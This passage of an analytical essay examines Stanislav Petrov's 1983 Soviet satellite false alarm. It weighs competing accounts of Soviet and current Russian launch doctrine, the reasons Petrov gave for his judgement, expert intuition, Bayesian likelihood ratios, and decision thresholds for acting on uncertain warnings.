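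This argument addresses the weakest point in Podvig's account, the gap between the plan and what people would do under pressure. Blair quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, who said that American policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks but that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Nuclear planners had built a process that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. If American practice drifted so far from policy, Soviet practice may have done the same. Perimeter, the backup that made waiting safe, was also not in regular service until 1985, so in September 1983 Soviet leaders had more reason than Podvig's description suggests to fear that a strike on Moscow would leave nobody able to respond.

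Blair knew the American side from the inside, but he had to learn about the Soviet side through research. He gives no source for the statement that the Soviet Union adopted launch on warning. His most detailed evidence is about Russia in the 1990s. He told Frontline that Russian command posts had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide what to do. He said Russia then relied on launch on warning more than ever because it could no longer afford to keep many submarines at sea or mobile missiles in the forests. The ten-minute limit may not have applied in 1983, when the forces were in better shape.

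In the same interview Blair said that, as far as he knew, no false alarm had activated the nuclear briefcases before a Norwegian research rocket did so in 1995. (Podvig doubts that it happened even then.) By Blair's account, then, the 1983 alarm never reached the point where leaders had to choose. He could still be right about what they would have chosen, but he had no Soviet example to go on. His prediction also assumes that leaders had been told the attack was real. For that to happen, the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would all have had to endorse the alarm, or at least not question it, while the radars showed nothing.

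Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counter-intelligence, knew Andropov well and described his distrust of American leaders as profound. Kalugin said the danger was that the leadership would think, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first." On this view, a confirmed alarm might have been dangerous even if nobody fired in response, because it would have strengthened a belief Andropov already held.

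Some documents support Kalugin's picture of Andropov. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Notes that the Archive published in 2013 record him warning the American envoy Averell Harriman in June 1983 that the superpowers were approaching a "red line" and could reach nuclear war through miscalculation. But the same collection suggests that not all Soviet political and military leaders feared an American first strike, and Andropov probably could not have ordered a launch without some of them. His warning to Harriman also implies that he knew his own side might miscalculate.

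Kalugin's career qualified him to speak about Andropov's state of mind but gave him no particular knowledge of missile procedures, and he did not explain in his remark how suspicion would have turned into an order. Podvig maintains that the Soviet Union had neither the ability nor a plan to launch a first strike against American strategic forces, whereas Blair thought that planners on both sides leaned towards a first strike. Kalugin's fear is most plausible as a warning about the days after a confirmed alarm, when Soviet leaders might have put their forces on higher alert and assumed the worst about every American movement.

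Dvorkin, the retired major general, played down Petrov's decision in an Associated Press story published by The Times of Israel. He said the leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating in any case. Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument when Petrov received an award there in 2006, stating that no decision on nuclear use could rest on a single source or system. The mission had an obvious interest in making Soviet command look safe. Dvorkin may have felt some of the same loyalty, but he was far better placed than Blair or Kalugin to know how the military expected a launch decision to work.

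Dvorkin's account is less reassuring than Podvig's. Radar confirmation comes before any explosion, so leaders who fired on it would be launching on warning, which Khromov said the Soviet Union never relied on. Dvorkin also treated launch on warning as a real option in a 2015 article for the Carnegie Moscow Center. He listed it among the three types of nuclear strike that emerged from the Cold War, and saw no reason to think that current strategies had discarded it.

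Although Dvorkin and Podvig disagree about Soviet doctrine, both their accounts imply that the alarm on 26 September could not have led to a launch, because it came only from satellites and there were no radar tracks or explosions to confirm it. Blair's prediction holds only if Soviet leaders would have fired on satellite data alone. That cannot be ruled out for a frightened leadership in 1983, but the people closest to the Soviet system say it was not the procedure, and nobody has produced a Soviet document or witness to show that it was.

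### A veto or an influential assessment?

Petrov's assessment was influential, but it was not a veto, because no missile launch was going to happen unless he stopped it. In *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Podvig says that nobody would have launched anything on that information and that Petrov could not have stopped or approved a retaliatory launch himself.

If Petrov had said nothing, his silence would not have counted as permission to launch, because a launch needed the active approval of people far above him. The alarm had probably already gone up the chain automatically. In that case, his superiors would have had the computer's alert without an explanation, and they would have telephoned him, checked with the radar divisions and tried to work out why the satellites were reporting five missiles. The General Staff might also have raised the readiness of some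 forces as a precaution. If the alarm had not gone up automatically, the higher command posts would have known nothing about it.

Confirming the alarm would have been much more dangerous. An officer who knew the satellites' software would have been vouching for them, and the early-warning army might have endorsed the warning and passed it on. The General Staff might then have woken the leadership. On Podvig's account, the worst likely result was the preliminary command. That command would not have launched any missiles, but it would have temporarily removed a major safeguard, because the system could then have transmitted a launch order and the reserve command post would have had conditional authority to give one. Any further mistake, such as a second false warning or a loss of communication with Moscow, would have mattered much more than on an ordinary night. American intelligence might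 also have noticed Soviet forces moving to higher readiness, and the United States might have raised its own.

This escalation would have become less likely as the radars stayed empty and, within about half an hour of the first alert, the five missiles failed to arrive. A confirmed alarm could have caused a war only if Soviet leaders had abandoned their own procedure during that half-hour, or if the alert itself had provoked a further clash. Both are possible but unlikely. Podvig wrote in 2022 that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept quiet or confirmed the alarm, and that Petrov did not know either.

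Petrov's report lowered the risk of war, though probably only slightly. It gave his superiors an early and correct reason to stand down, and spared them a decision they might have handled badly. He deserves the same credit whatever the size of that risk, because he had to judge the alarm without knowing how his superiors would use his answer.

### What Russia's current doctrine would change

Podvig's reassurance about 1983 depends mostly on the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions, and Russia no longer commits itself to waiting. The nuclear deterrence policy it published in June 2020, translated by the American research organisation CNA (2020), sets out the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy* quotes one condition as the "arrival of reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies.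 The Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy* reports that this condition was new to formal Russian policy, although Putin had already described in an interview something that sounded like launch on warning.

Putin approved a new version on 19 November 2024, available in English as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024). It kept the condition about ballistic missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. Podvig notes that it also added a condition based on reliable data about a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles. He adds that it does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear.

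These conditions permit a nuclear response without requiring one. Podvig thinks Russia may have published them partly to make an attacker less sure how it would respond. The geography that made launch on warning impractical for the Soviet Union has not changed, and he suspects the basic command procedure has not changed much either. But he thinks false alarms would become more dangerous if Russia actually adopted launch on warning, and that hostility between Russia and the United States is more intense than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis.

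If an alarm like Petrov's happened under the current doctrine, the small number of missiles would offer less protection. The condition for aircraft and other air and space weapons specifies a massive launch, but the one for ballistic missiles sets no minimum, so five missiles could meet it. Whether they did would then depend mainly on whether the information about the launch was "reliable". An officer's report that the satellites were wrong would give leaders direct grounds to say that the condition had not been met, while wrongly confirming the alarm would help to meet it.

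Radar would probably still matter, because the policy requires that the missiles be attacking Russia or an ally, and satellites alone are poor at showing where a missile is going. Top leaders would also still have to agree to a launch. But if they accepted the data as reliable, they could now order one under their published policy before the absence of explosions proved the alarm false.

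## What did Petrov's judgement rest on?

Petrov explained his decision to reporters many times, but always at least ten years after the alarm. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their own decisions accurately. A reason Petrov gave his first interviewers is more likely to have been in his mind in 1983 than one he first mentioned thirty years after the alarm.

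Petrov's reasons also differ in how strongly they support his judgement. An observation is evidence of a false alarm only if it is more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. Statisticians call the ratio of these two probabilities the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, the observation may feel reassuring but is not evidence either way.

### The reasons he gave

The best-documented reason for Petrov's judgement is the number of missiles. Briefings had taught him that an American attack would be massive, so he expected hundreds of missiles, but the warning system showed five. Forden and colleagues reported this reason in 2000, Petrov repeated it to Knight Ridder in 2004, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives it as his main reason.

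The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm, since five could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. In a May 2004 interview with the Moscow News, Petrov added that an attack would not start from a single base. This is much the same point, since a large strike would have drawn on several missile fields.

The small number of missiles was weaker evidence of a false alarm in the first minutes than it looks now, because the alerts arrived one at a time. A huge salvo would also have appeared at first as one missile, then two, then five, and Petrov could not know that the count would stop there. After the fifth alert, each minute without another made a massive attack less likely. The small number also did little to rule out an accidental launch. If a technical fault in Montana had launched a handful of missiles, his screen would have looked the same, and "false alarm" would have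 been the wrong report.

Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely. He told Knight Ridder that relations with the United States could not have been worse, but that anyone who launched such an attack would have to be "completely crazy". He seems to have reached this view despite his training, because he told the Danish newspaper *Weekendavisen* that the military had taught its officers that the Americans might easily decide to attack. According to Podvig, Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, which helped the people reading the warnings dismiss false ones. Petrov held his view before the siren sounded, so it isn't evidence from that night, but it affects how much evidence he should have needed afterwards.

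Petrov's distrust of the satellites also appears in an early account. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the *Peace Magazine* reprint of the article by Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), includes an editor's note that draws on what Petrov told the *Washington Post*. According to the note, he judged the alarm false in less than five minutes, "largely on a guess", and knew the system had flaws.

Petrov had good grounds to distrust Oko. Russia Matters reports that it went into service before it was fully ready. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) quotes correspondence from Vasily Lata, a retired Russian lieutenant general, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and that commanders had not yet connected them to the system for controlling the forces. Lata's account seems to conflict with Oko's formal acceptance in December 1982, although a military can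 formally accept a system before anyone relies on it.

Distrust of a machine lowers the value of all its alerts, including the true ones. Petrov's distrust gave him a reason to look for something odd about this alert, and a report of only five missiles was odd.

Only some accounts mention the operators who watched the satellite picture and saw no missiles. They appear in the 2013 BBC interview and in Podvig's account, which relies on David Hoffman's 2009 book, but not in the Knight Ridder story. A sceptical article from PIR Center, a Russian think tank, objects that Petrov said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use what the operators told him, and in others that their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. Both could be true, because an officer can take notice of something that the rules tell him to ignore. One weakness of the article is its claim that the army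 discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident, since he left the service in 1984, nine years before the story came out.

The operators' report was real evidence of a false alarm, but its strength depends on how often they would have missed a real launch. A rising missile should have appeared as a moving bright spot against black space, and a person might well tell it from a patch of sunlit cloud. But the operators and the computer relied on the same sensor, and if sunlight had dazzled it, a real missile might have been hard to see as well. According to its catalogue entry, *Interview with Stanislav Petrov* (2007), an unpublished 55-page transcript, covers the system's difficulty in distinguishing between "light spots, satellites and missiles".

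Of the reasons given for Petrov's judgement, radar silence is the most likely to come partly from hindsight. Petrov cited it to the Associated Press in 2015, and Russia Matters and Physics Today list it. The Times of Israel story adds that he knew the radars were more reliable than the satellites. But if Petrov called within five minutes, warheads from Montana would still have been below the radars' horizon, so radar silence was almost equally likely whether or not the attack was real. It must have comforted him later, while he waited to find out whether he was right, and after thirty years he may have confused that wait with the minutes before his call.

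Petrov's oddest reason for doubting the alert was that it seemed too strong and too clear. He said in the BBC interview that the computer put a target through 28 or 29 levels of checks before it issued an alert, and that he doubted a target could pass them all in those circumstances.

Passing 29 checks is evidence that the missiles were real, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether the checks were independent. If they all examined the same bright spot from the same sensor, a reflection that passed the first could pass the rest, and 29 passes would be little better evidence than one. Petrov went further and treated a perfect score as a sign of error. That would be sound if real launches usually scored worse, for example because cloud or distance blurred them. Petrov had worked on the algorithms and might have known this, but he did not explain it in the interview. Without that knowledge,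 distrusting a perfect score is dangerous, because an officer who distrusts strong alerts as well as weak ones will never believe any alert.

### An engineer in the commander's chair

Petrov had earned top honours as an engineering student in Kiev and worked on the first Soviet warning satellites. According to TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), he also helped to design and install the control centre. This background, and his regular work on the algorithms, made him more likely than most officers to treat the word on the red screen as the output of a program that he and his colleagues were still correcting, rather than as proof of a launch from Montana.

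Petrov gave the BBC a different explanation. He said he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that any of them would have raised the alarm.

It's hard to know how civilian his education was, since the Sun Journal story calls him a "military engineer trained in Kiev" but says he joined the army only after his degree. In 2004 he had also been less sure about his colleagues, telling *Weekendavisen* that it was difficult to know whether others would have acted differently because nobody else in the country had been in his situation.

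The earlier answer is better. Another duty officer would have seen the same five missiles, had the same briefings about a massive attack and heard the same report from the operators. He might have lacked Petrov's feel for the software and might have been more afraid to depart from procedure. Lata says the officers on duty at the new complex had no experience and that the event took them completely by surprise. This supports Petrov's doubts about his colleagues, but it applies to Petrov too.

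Podvig describes an incident in the mid-1970s in which a technical fault sent the command posts of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty posts obeyed. The others recognised that the order was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The comparison with Petrov is loose, because the order did not come with a warning that missiles were on the way, and Podvig doesn't explain how the officers knew it was a mistake. Still, these were professional soldiers, so the incident counts against the idea that only a man with a civilian education would have questioned the computer.

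### Was the gut feeling expert intuition?

Petrov described "a funny feeling in my gut" to the *Washington Post*. Chatham House, the British policy institute, uses the incident as an example of an officer who trusted his gut feeling. A military could plan on its officers having such a feeling only if it came from skill, which others could acquire, rather than luck.

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how professional intuition fails, while Klein studied experts whose intuition works well, such as fire crew commanders. They wrote their 2009 article to find out when intuition can be trusted, and were surprised to agree. Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

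Intuition of this kind needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and people who have learned those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire crews and neonatal nurses have both. A fire commander, for example, sees many burning buildings and soon finds out which floors collapse. Stock pickers lack reliable cues because share prices already reflect the ones the public can see. Kahneman and Klein write that without practice, a correct intuition can only be a "lucky accident".

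Petrov met these conditions for one half of the problem, and could plausibly have come to recognise when the system was malfunctioning. He worked on the software day to day, and its false signals would have had regular causes that he could learn. Feedback was also fast, since half an hour without an explosion would show that a warning was false.

No Soviet officer had ever seen a real American attack on a screen, so Petrov knew what one might look like only from exercises, which could be no better than the assumptions of the people who wrote them. His only experience of alerts outside exercises was of false ones. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked environment* for settings where feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is a physician who predicted typhoid in his patients and then infected them with his unwashed hands. A peacetime warning centre is a milder case. An officer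 who dismisses every alarm is right every time, so he grows more confident without getting better at recognising an attack.

Kahneman and Klein also observe that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. This describes Petrov, who was an expert on Oko but an amateur on American intentions. They add that one mark of a true expert is recognising when a case doesn't fit any familiar pattern. A physician who notices this switches from habit to a deliberate search for the diagnosis. Petrov noticed that an attack of five missiles did not fit, and the arguments he gave later are the kind that such a search would produce. On this reading his judgement combined skill with ordinary reasoning, so "gut feeling" is an incomplete description of it. But his skill was in spotting a strange alert, and there is no reason to think he would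 have been equally good at recognising a genuine one.

### An illustrative calculation

Figures make it easier to see how much the number of missiles mattered. Those used here are invented, because nobody knows the true ones.

Suppose the chance of an American attack on a night like 26 September is 1 in 10,000. Assume an attack would have a 1% chance of appearing on the screen as five launches, since a real one would almost certainly be larger. Assume also that on a night without an attack, there is a 1% chance that a fault will produce a false alarm of five launches. That rate would produce three or four such alarms a year, which is not absurd for a new system known for its faults.

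Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

odds of attack after the alert = odds of attack before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 1% divided by 1%, or 1, so the chance of an attack is still 1 in 10,000, even though the siren is sounding and the computer has given the alert its highest rating.

Now suppose the same kind of fault had shown hundreds of missiles. A real attack would look like this 90% of the time, and a fault might do so on only 1 night in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000. The odds of an attack rise to about 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%.

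The same result comes from counting. Of 100 million such nights, 10,000 would bring an attack and the rest would not.

| | Screen shows five launches | Screen shows hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a real attack | 100 | 9,000 |
| Nights with a false alarm | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Chance that the attack is real | 1 in 10,000 | about 47% |

The conclusion about five launches holds even under very different assumptions. If the tension of 1983 made an attack ten times more likely, a real attack had a 10% chance of showing as five launches, and false alarms of this kind were ten times rarer, the chance of a real attack would still be only about 9%. The conclusion about hundreds of launches depends much more on the assumptions. Making an attack ten times more likely, so that its chance that night was 1 in 1,000, is enough to raise the probability of a real attack from 47% to about 90%.

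The error was easy to catch because the fault produced a picture that a real attack would hardly ever produce. To recognise it, an officer needed to know only that a first strike would be massive. If the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, that knowledge would have suggested a real attack, and he would have had to rely on his weaker reasons for doubt. Suppose, again for illustration, that the operators would miss a real attack one time in five and would correctly see nothing in nine false alarms out of ten. If they reported seeing nothing, the probability of a real attack would fall from 47% to about 17%, which few commanders would find reassuring. Errors of this harder kind do happen, and American displays have shown thousands of missiles that did not exist.

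A computer could also have applied Petrov's best reason. Oko's software already graded threats by size, and its designers could have written a rule that marked a handful of launches from one base as a probable fault, though apparently nobody had. Petrov could use what he knew about strategy without anyone having programmed it, which is a real advantage of having a person there. That advantage is greatest against errors nobody foresaw, and it shrinks once designers have thought of the same point.

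### How he could feel "50-50"

Petrov told the BBC, the Associated Press and TIME that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. If the calculation is even roughly right, he overestimated the danger by a factor of thousands.

The figure may be partly a manner of speaking. In 2004 Petrov had said only that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, and people often say 50-50 when they mean that they don't know. It's also a natural answer for somebody with a siren going. The computer was either right or wrong, the alert had the highest rating, and the screen didn't show how many nights had passed without an attack. Psychologists have long known that professionals neglect such background frequencies when they consider a single case. Kahneman and Klein trace the finding to a 1954 review by Paul Meehl, who thought it helped to explain why simple statistical formulas predicted better than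 clinicians did. Kahneman and Klein also conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is correct. They were mostly concerned with experts who feel too sure, but an expert can also be right for good reasons and feel very unsure.

An officer who believes the odds are even must still report something, so he has to consider which mistake would be worse. Petrov told TIME that he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. Yet in the same year he told the Associated Press that he had no time for such thoughts and only had to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

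Petrov told the Russian news site MosNews that he had imagined facing the decision while on duty and had resolved not to take responsibility for unleashing a world war. If he had settled the matter beforehand, he did not need to think about it when the siren sounded. But the same reluctance would also have pushed him towards calling a real attack a false alarm, if the evidence had seemed as evenly balanced as he said it did that night.

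His superiors could not have allowed for this, because all they heard was a firm report that the alarm was false.

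## How many minutes did Petrov have, and why was it safe to wait?

If Petrov's superiors had time to wait for better evidence, they did not have to rely on his word. How much time they had depends on the decision, because judging an alarm and firing missiles have different deadlines.

### The timetable of an attack from Montana

The missiles that the computer reported would have taken about 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. Forden and colleagues estimate that radar gave leaders at most 15 minutes to decide. The satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

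| Minutes after launch | What would have happened in a real attack |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | The missiles rise high enough for Oko to detect them, and the siren sounds |
| Up to about 7 | Petrov makes his report, if he took less than five minutes |
| 10 to 15 | The warheads rise above the radars' horizon |
| 25 to 30 | The first warheads land |

On this timetable Petrov used about a quarter of the flight time. No rule required him to hurry, but he told the BBC that every second he delayed took valuable time from the military and political leadership. That was true only if the leaders were prepared to act on satellite data alone. If they also wanted radar evidence, they could not have decided anything in the first ten minutes, so Petrov could use those minutes without delaying their decision.

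Oko therefore gave officers like Petrov more time to assess an attack but, as Podvig argues, gave their leaders hardly any more time to decide. In 2006 Podvig calculated the timing for a range of attacks on Russia, including from submarines, with the sensors of that period. Russia might detect nothing until about 20 minutes before impact, and confirmation from a second type of sensor might come only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. The United States would usually have evidence from both types of sensor 20 to 25 minutes before impact.

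The time a government has to decide on a launch depends on whether it plans to fire before enemy warheads land. If it does, it must leave time to send the order and get its missiles clear of their silos. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh 1985), a US Navy officer's thesis, includes a time line of the American warning process on which the last possible moment to decide comes before impact. A 1975 RAND Corporation report, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If Soviet missiles needed about as long, leaders with 15 minutes of radar warning would have had about eight minutes to hear the report, hold a conference call and agree.

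A government willing to retaliate after being hit, as the Soviet leadership probably was in 1983, does not have to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles land. Neither Petrov nor anyone above him had to determine whether the alarm was real within the 25 to 30 minutes the missiles would have taken to arrive.

Other missiles would have allowed much less time. According to Podvig, an American submarine close to Russian territory could hit Moscow in 15 minutes or less, and the KGB expected a Pershing II to take only four to six. Petrov's screen showed the type of missile that would have taken longest to arrive.

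### What waiting bought

Waiting would first bring independent confirmation from the radars. Podvig (1994) notes that the Soviet Union could not always count on this, because it never completed its radar network. In Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), he goes further, saying that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites. The article objects that radar provided this check in 1983. Podvig's point holds for leaders who have to fire before impact, but leaders who are prepared to wait can use evidence that arrives 15 or even ten minutes before it.

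In the invented example from the discussion of Petrov's judgement, hundreds of launches on the screen meant about a 47% chance of a real attack, and the operators' report that they saw no missiles lowered it only to about 17%. If the radars would miss a massive attack one time in 1,000, and would show nothing on almost every night without one, then seeing nothing on radar would lower the 47% chance to less than 0.1% (odds of 0.9 to 1 become 0.0009 to 1). Waiting another ten minutes or so could therefore have cleared up even the alarm that Petrov would have found hardest to dismiss.

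The 1978 false alarm, caused by training data, is a precedent for waiting. The early-warning army cancelled the warning only about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land, according to Podvig, and nobody had started the launch procedure.

Radar evidence has another limit besides the gaps in the Soviet network. Although a second sensor guards against faults in the first, both can correctly detect a rocket that isn't part of a nuclear attack. A 2016 RAND paper, available through Russia Matters, gives the example of American intercontinental missiles converted to carry conventional weapons, whose launch could look nuclear to both satellites and radars.

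The absence of explosions would show that the alarm was false, but a government that waits for that evidence has to accept that in a real attack the first warheads will land before it responds. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on how much worse off the delay would leave the government.

### When is it better to act?

Suppose a commander must either act against a threat or wait. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. Let *W* be the cost of waiting if it is real, and *A* the cost of acting if it is not. Each cost includes only the harm that the other choice would have avoided. Waiting then has an expected cost of *p* × *W*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Acting is better when

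*p* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

Adding *p* × *A* to both sides gives *p* × (*A* + *W*) > *A*, and therefore

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *W*)

The threshold on the right-hand side is the harm from a wrong action divided by the combined harm of the two mistakes. Only the ratio between the two harms matters, so a commander who knows that one mistake is nine times worse than the other doesn't need to measure how bad either one is.

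Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic medical version, in which the threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain before they start chemotherapy, because it is very toxic.

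Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, applied the idea to nuclear war while working at RAND. He called the threshold the "critical risk", the probability of an enemy attack at which a government would be indifferent between striking and waiting. It equals the loss in going from peace to striking first, divided by the loss in going from peace to being struck first. This is the same formula, because the second loss is the first plus the extra harm of being struck first.

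The costs in the following examples are invented, and each example assumes that acting works.

Suppose a country's nuclear force can survive a strike, and launching by mistake would be 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack. Launching would then be the better choice only if the probability of a real attack were above 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%.

Most of the harm from a nuclear attack would occur whether or not the government waited to retaliate, because retaliatory missiles cannot stop warheads already on their way. If the attack is real, a government that waits loses the missiles destroyed in their silos and some of its power to retaliate. This loss is fairly small if it expects enough missiles to survive. Firing at a false alarm, however, starts a nuclear war.

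Petrov said he thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50. At those odds, waiting has an expected loss of 0.5 and launching has an expected loss of 49.5, so waiting was safe even though Petrov might have been wrong. A leader who shared his doubts should have waited, and so should one who was 90% sure that the missiles were real.

A ratio of 99 to 1 is probably too low. A government that fired whenever it was exactly 99% sure would start a war by mistake once in every hundred such launches, which few people would accept. Waiting for explosions amounts to setting the threshold close to 100%.

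The threshold for firing falls quickly if the missile force is vulnerable. If a first strike would destroy nearly all of a government's missiles, and its leaders consider that as bad as an accidental war, both losses are 99 and the threshold is 50%. Petrov's guess would then have been exactly at the threshold.

Ellsberg's paper describes how this can happen. One of his examples is a proposal to base vulnerable, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would do little to deter a well-planned Soviet attack, but they would increase the damage from an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would need less certainty that one was coming before they struck. The Soviet fear of the Pershing II in 1983 followed similar logic. Ellsberg recommended submarines, hardened silos and mobile missiles instead, because a force that is hard to destroy gives the enemy little reason to strike first. The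 economist Thomas Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, likewise wanted forces that did not have to go off "when the lights start flashing".

American analysts tried to calculate these risks soon after Petrov's alarm. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies ranging from launch on impact to launch on warning. They developed a method for calculating, under each policy, the probability of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond to a real one. Marsh found that accidental war was not very likely under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

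Suppose a warship faces an aircraft that may be an airliner, and the ship has about as many people on board as the airliner would. The crew may die if the captain holds fire and the aircraft is hostile, and the passengers die if the captain fires and it is an airliner. If the two losses are equal, the threshold for firing is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

If the captain thinks an attack is 70% likely, waiting has an expected loss of 0.7 and firing 0.3, so waiting is more than twice as dangerous. The choice is also much harder to put off. An aircraft 20 nautical miles away flying at 400 knots will reach the ship in three minutes, and it may release a missile long before then. The captain can use the remaining time to radio the aircraft or see whether it turns away. But once the aircraft has fired, the ship can't recover what it lost by waiting, whereas a government with a secure nuclear force can still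 retaliate.

When a ship's gun defends against drones over empty sea, firing at nothing wastes some ammunition, but failing to fire at a real drone may let the ship be hit. If the second error is 999 times as bad as the first, the gun should fire when the probability of a real drone is above 1 / (1 + 999), or 0.1%.

Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, describes two errors a warning system can make: an observer may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. The first error could provoke an attack on the enemy in his example, but a gun that shoots at a seagull over empty sea only wastes a few rounds. A sailor who insists on being even 50% sure before letting the gun fire will therefore let through many drones that it should have stopped.

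The threshold is low only if the sea is empty. Suppose half of the false contacts are the ship's own helicopter, and shooting it down would be a loss of 500. The average loss from firing wrongly then rises from 1 to about 250, and the threshold rises to about 20%. In that case, a person who knows where the helicopter is would be much more useful than one who only watches the gun.

| | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of waiting wrongly | Threshold | Better choice at 70% |
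|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear force that can absorb a strike | 99 | 1 | 99% | Wait |
| Warship and possible airliner | 1 | 1 | 50% | Fire |
| Gun over empty sea | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | Fire |

The last column shows why Petrov's case is a poor guide to the others. Three commanders with the same evidence and equally good judgement should not all do the same thing. Holding back is the cautious choice for a nuclear force that can absorb a strike, but on the warship it may get the crew killed, and at the gun it is nearly always a mistake.

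### Smaller steps have lower thresholds

A government that receives a warning has options besides launching or waiting. How much evidence it needs depends on the step, and weak evidence may be enough for a step that has little downside and can be undone.

According to *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), the duty officer at Strategic Air Command could order bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines even when the data were ambiguous, apparently without waiting for a conference of senior officers. If losing the bombers on the ground is 49 times as bad as starting the engines needlessly, the order is justified once the probability of an attack exceeds 2%. The Soviet preliminary command was a more serious step than starting engines, but it too had a lower threshold than a launch.

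*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) considers an intelligence analyst who must either warn a decision maker now or wait until more is known. Petrov's position was slightly different, since the computer's alarm had probably gone up the chain already and he had to say whether he believed it. If he had wrongly called a real attack false, the radars would have begun to show the mistake within about ten minutes. His superiors would have lost some time to prepare, but not the ability to retaliate. If he had wrongly confirmed the alarm, they might have started preparing for war. Reporting a false alarm was therefore the safer choice, as long as his superiors were willing to wait for explosions before retaliating.

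### Costs that a commander cannot compare

The formula needs a ratio, and there may be no agreed way to find one. A captain has a special duty to the crew, while the passengers on an airliner are civilians who have accepted no risk. Some people would count a passenger's life and a sailor's life equally, some would say a warship's crew should accept extra danger to protect civilians, and some would refuse to compare the two. The ratio also depends on whose losses count. Soviet leaders who cared nothing for American lives would still have had to count the Soviet lives lost when the United States struck back.

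Disagreement about how bad each error is does little harm in the nuclear example, since the right response to a doubtful alarm is to wait whether an accidental nuclear war is 99 or 10,000 times worse than a delayed retaliation. It does little harm over empty sea either. But a captain who considers losing the airliner three times worse than losing the ship should fire only if the chance of attack is above 75%, while one who considers losing the ship three times worse should fire if it is above 25%. At a 50% chance of attack, the first should hold fire and the second should shoot, so the formula is least helpful for the hardest decisions.

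The probability is also uncertain. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of warning systems, notes that such estimates may rest on so little evidence that they are "fuzzy". Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, observed that many people facing this kind of uncertainty act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate. This could push a captain toward firing or holding fire, depending on whether the worst outcome that comes to mind is a sunken ship or a planeload of dead passengers.

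Ellsberg called his model, at most, "a machine for asking useful questions". It can be used to separate what a commander has to judge on the spot from what other people can settle beforehand. Only the commander can estimate the probability that a particular contact is hostile, and may have very little time to do so. But a navy can discuss for years how much danger its crews should accept to protect a possible airliner, and give its captains an answer before they go to sea.

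## How typical was 1983 among false warnings of missile attack?

False warnings of missile attack were common during the Cold War, and officers dismissed nearly all of them quickly. The best count is American and comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), which looked at how often four military command posts had to confer about a possible attack. The most important was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado that received the data from every warning sensor. The others were Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its back-up in Maryland.

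Duty officers could call three kinds of telephone conference. In a *missile display conference*, they compared what their screens showed. A *threat assessment conference* added senior officers, who could order steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have added the president.

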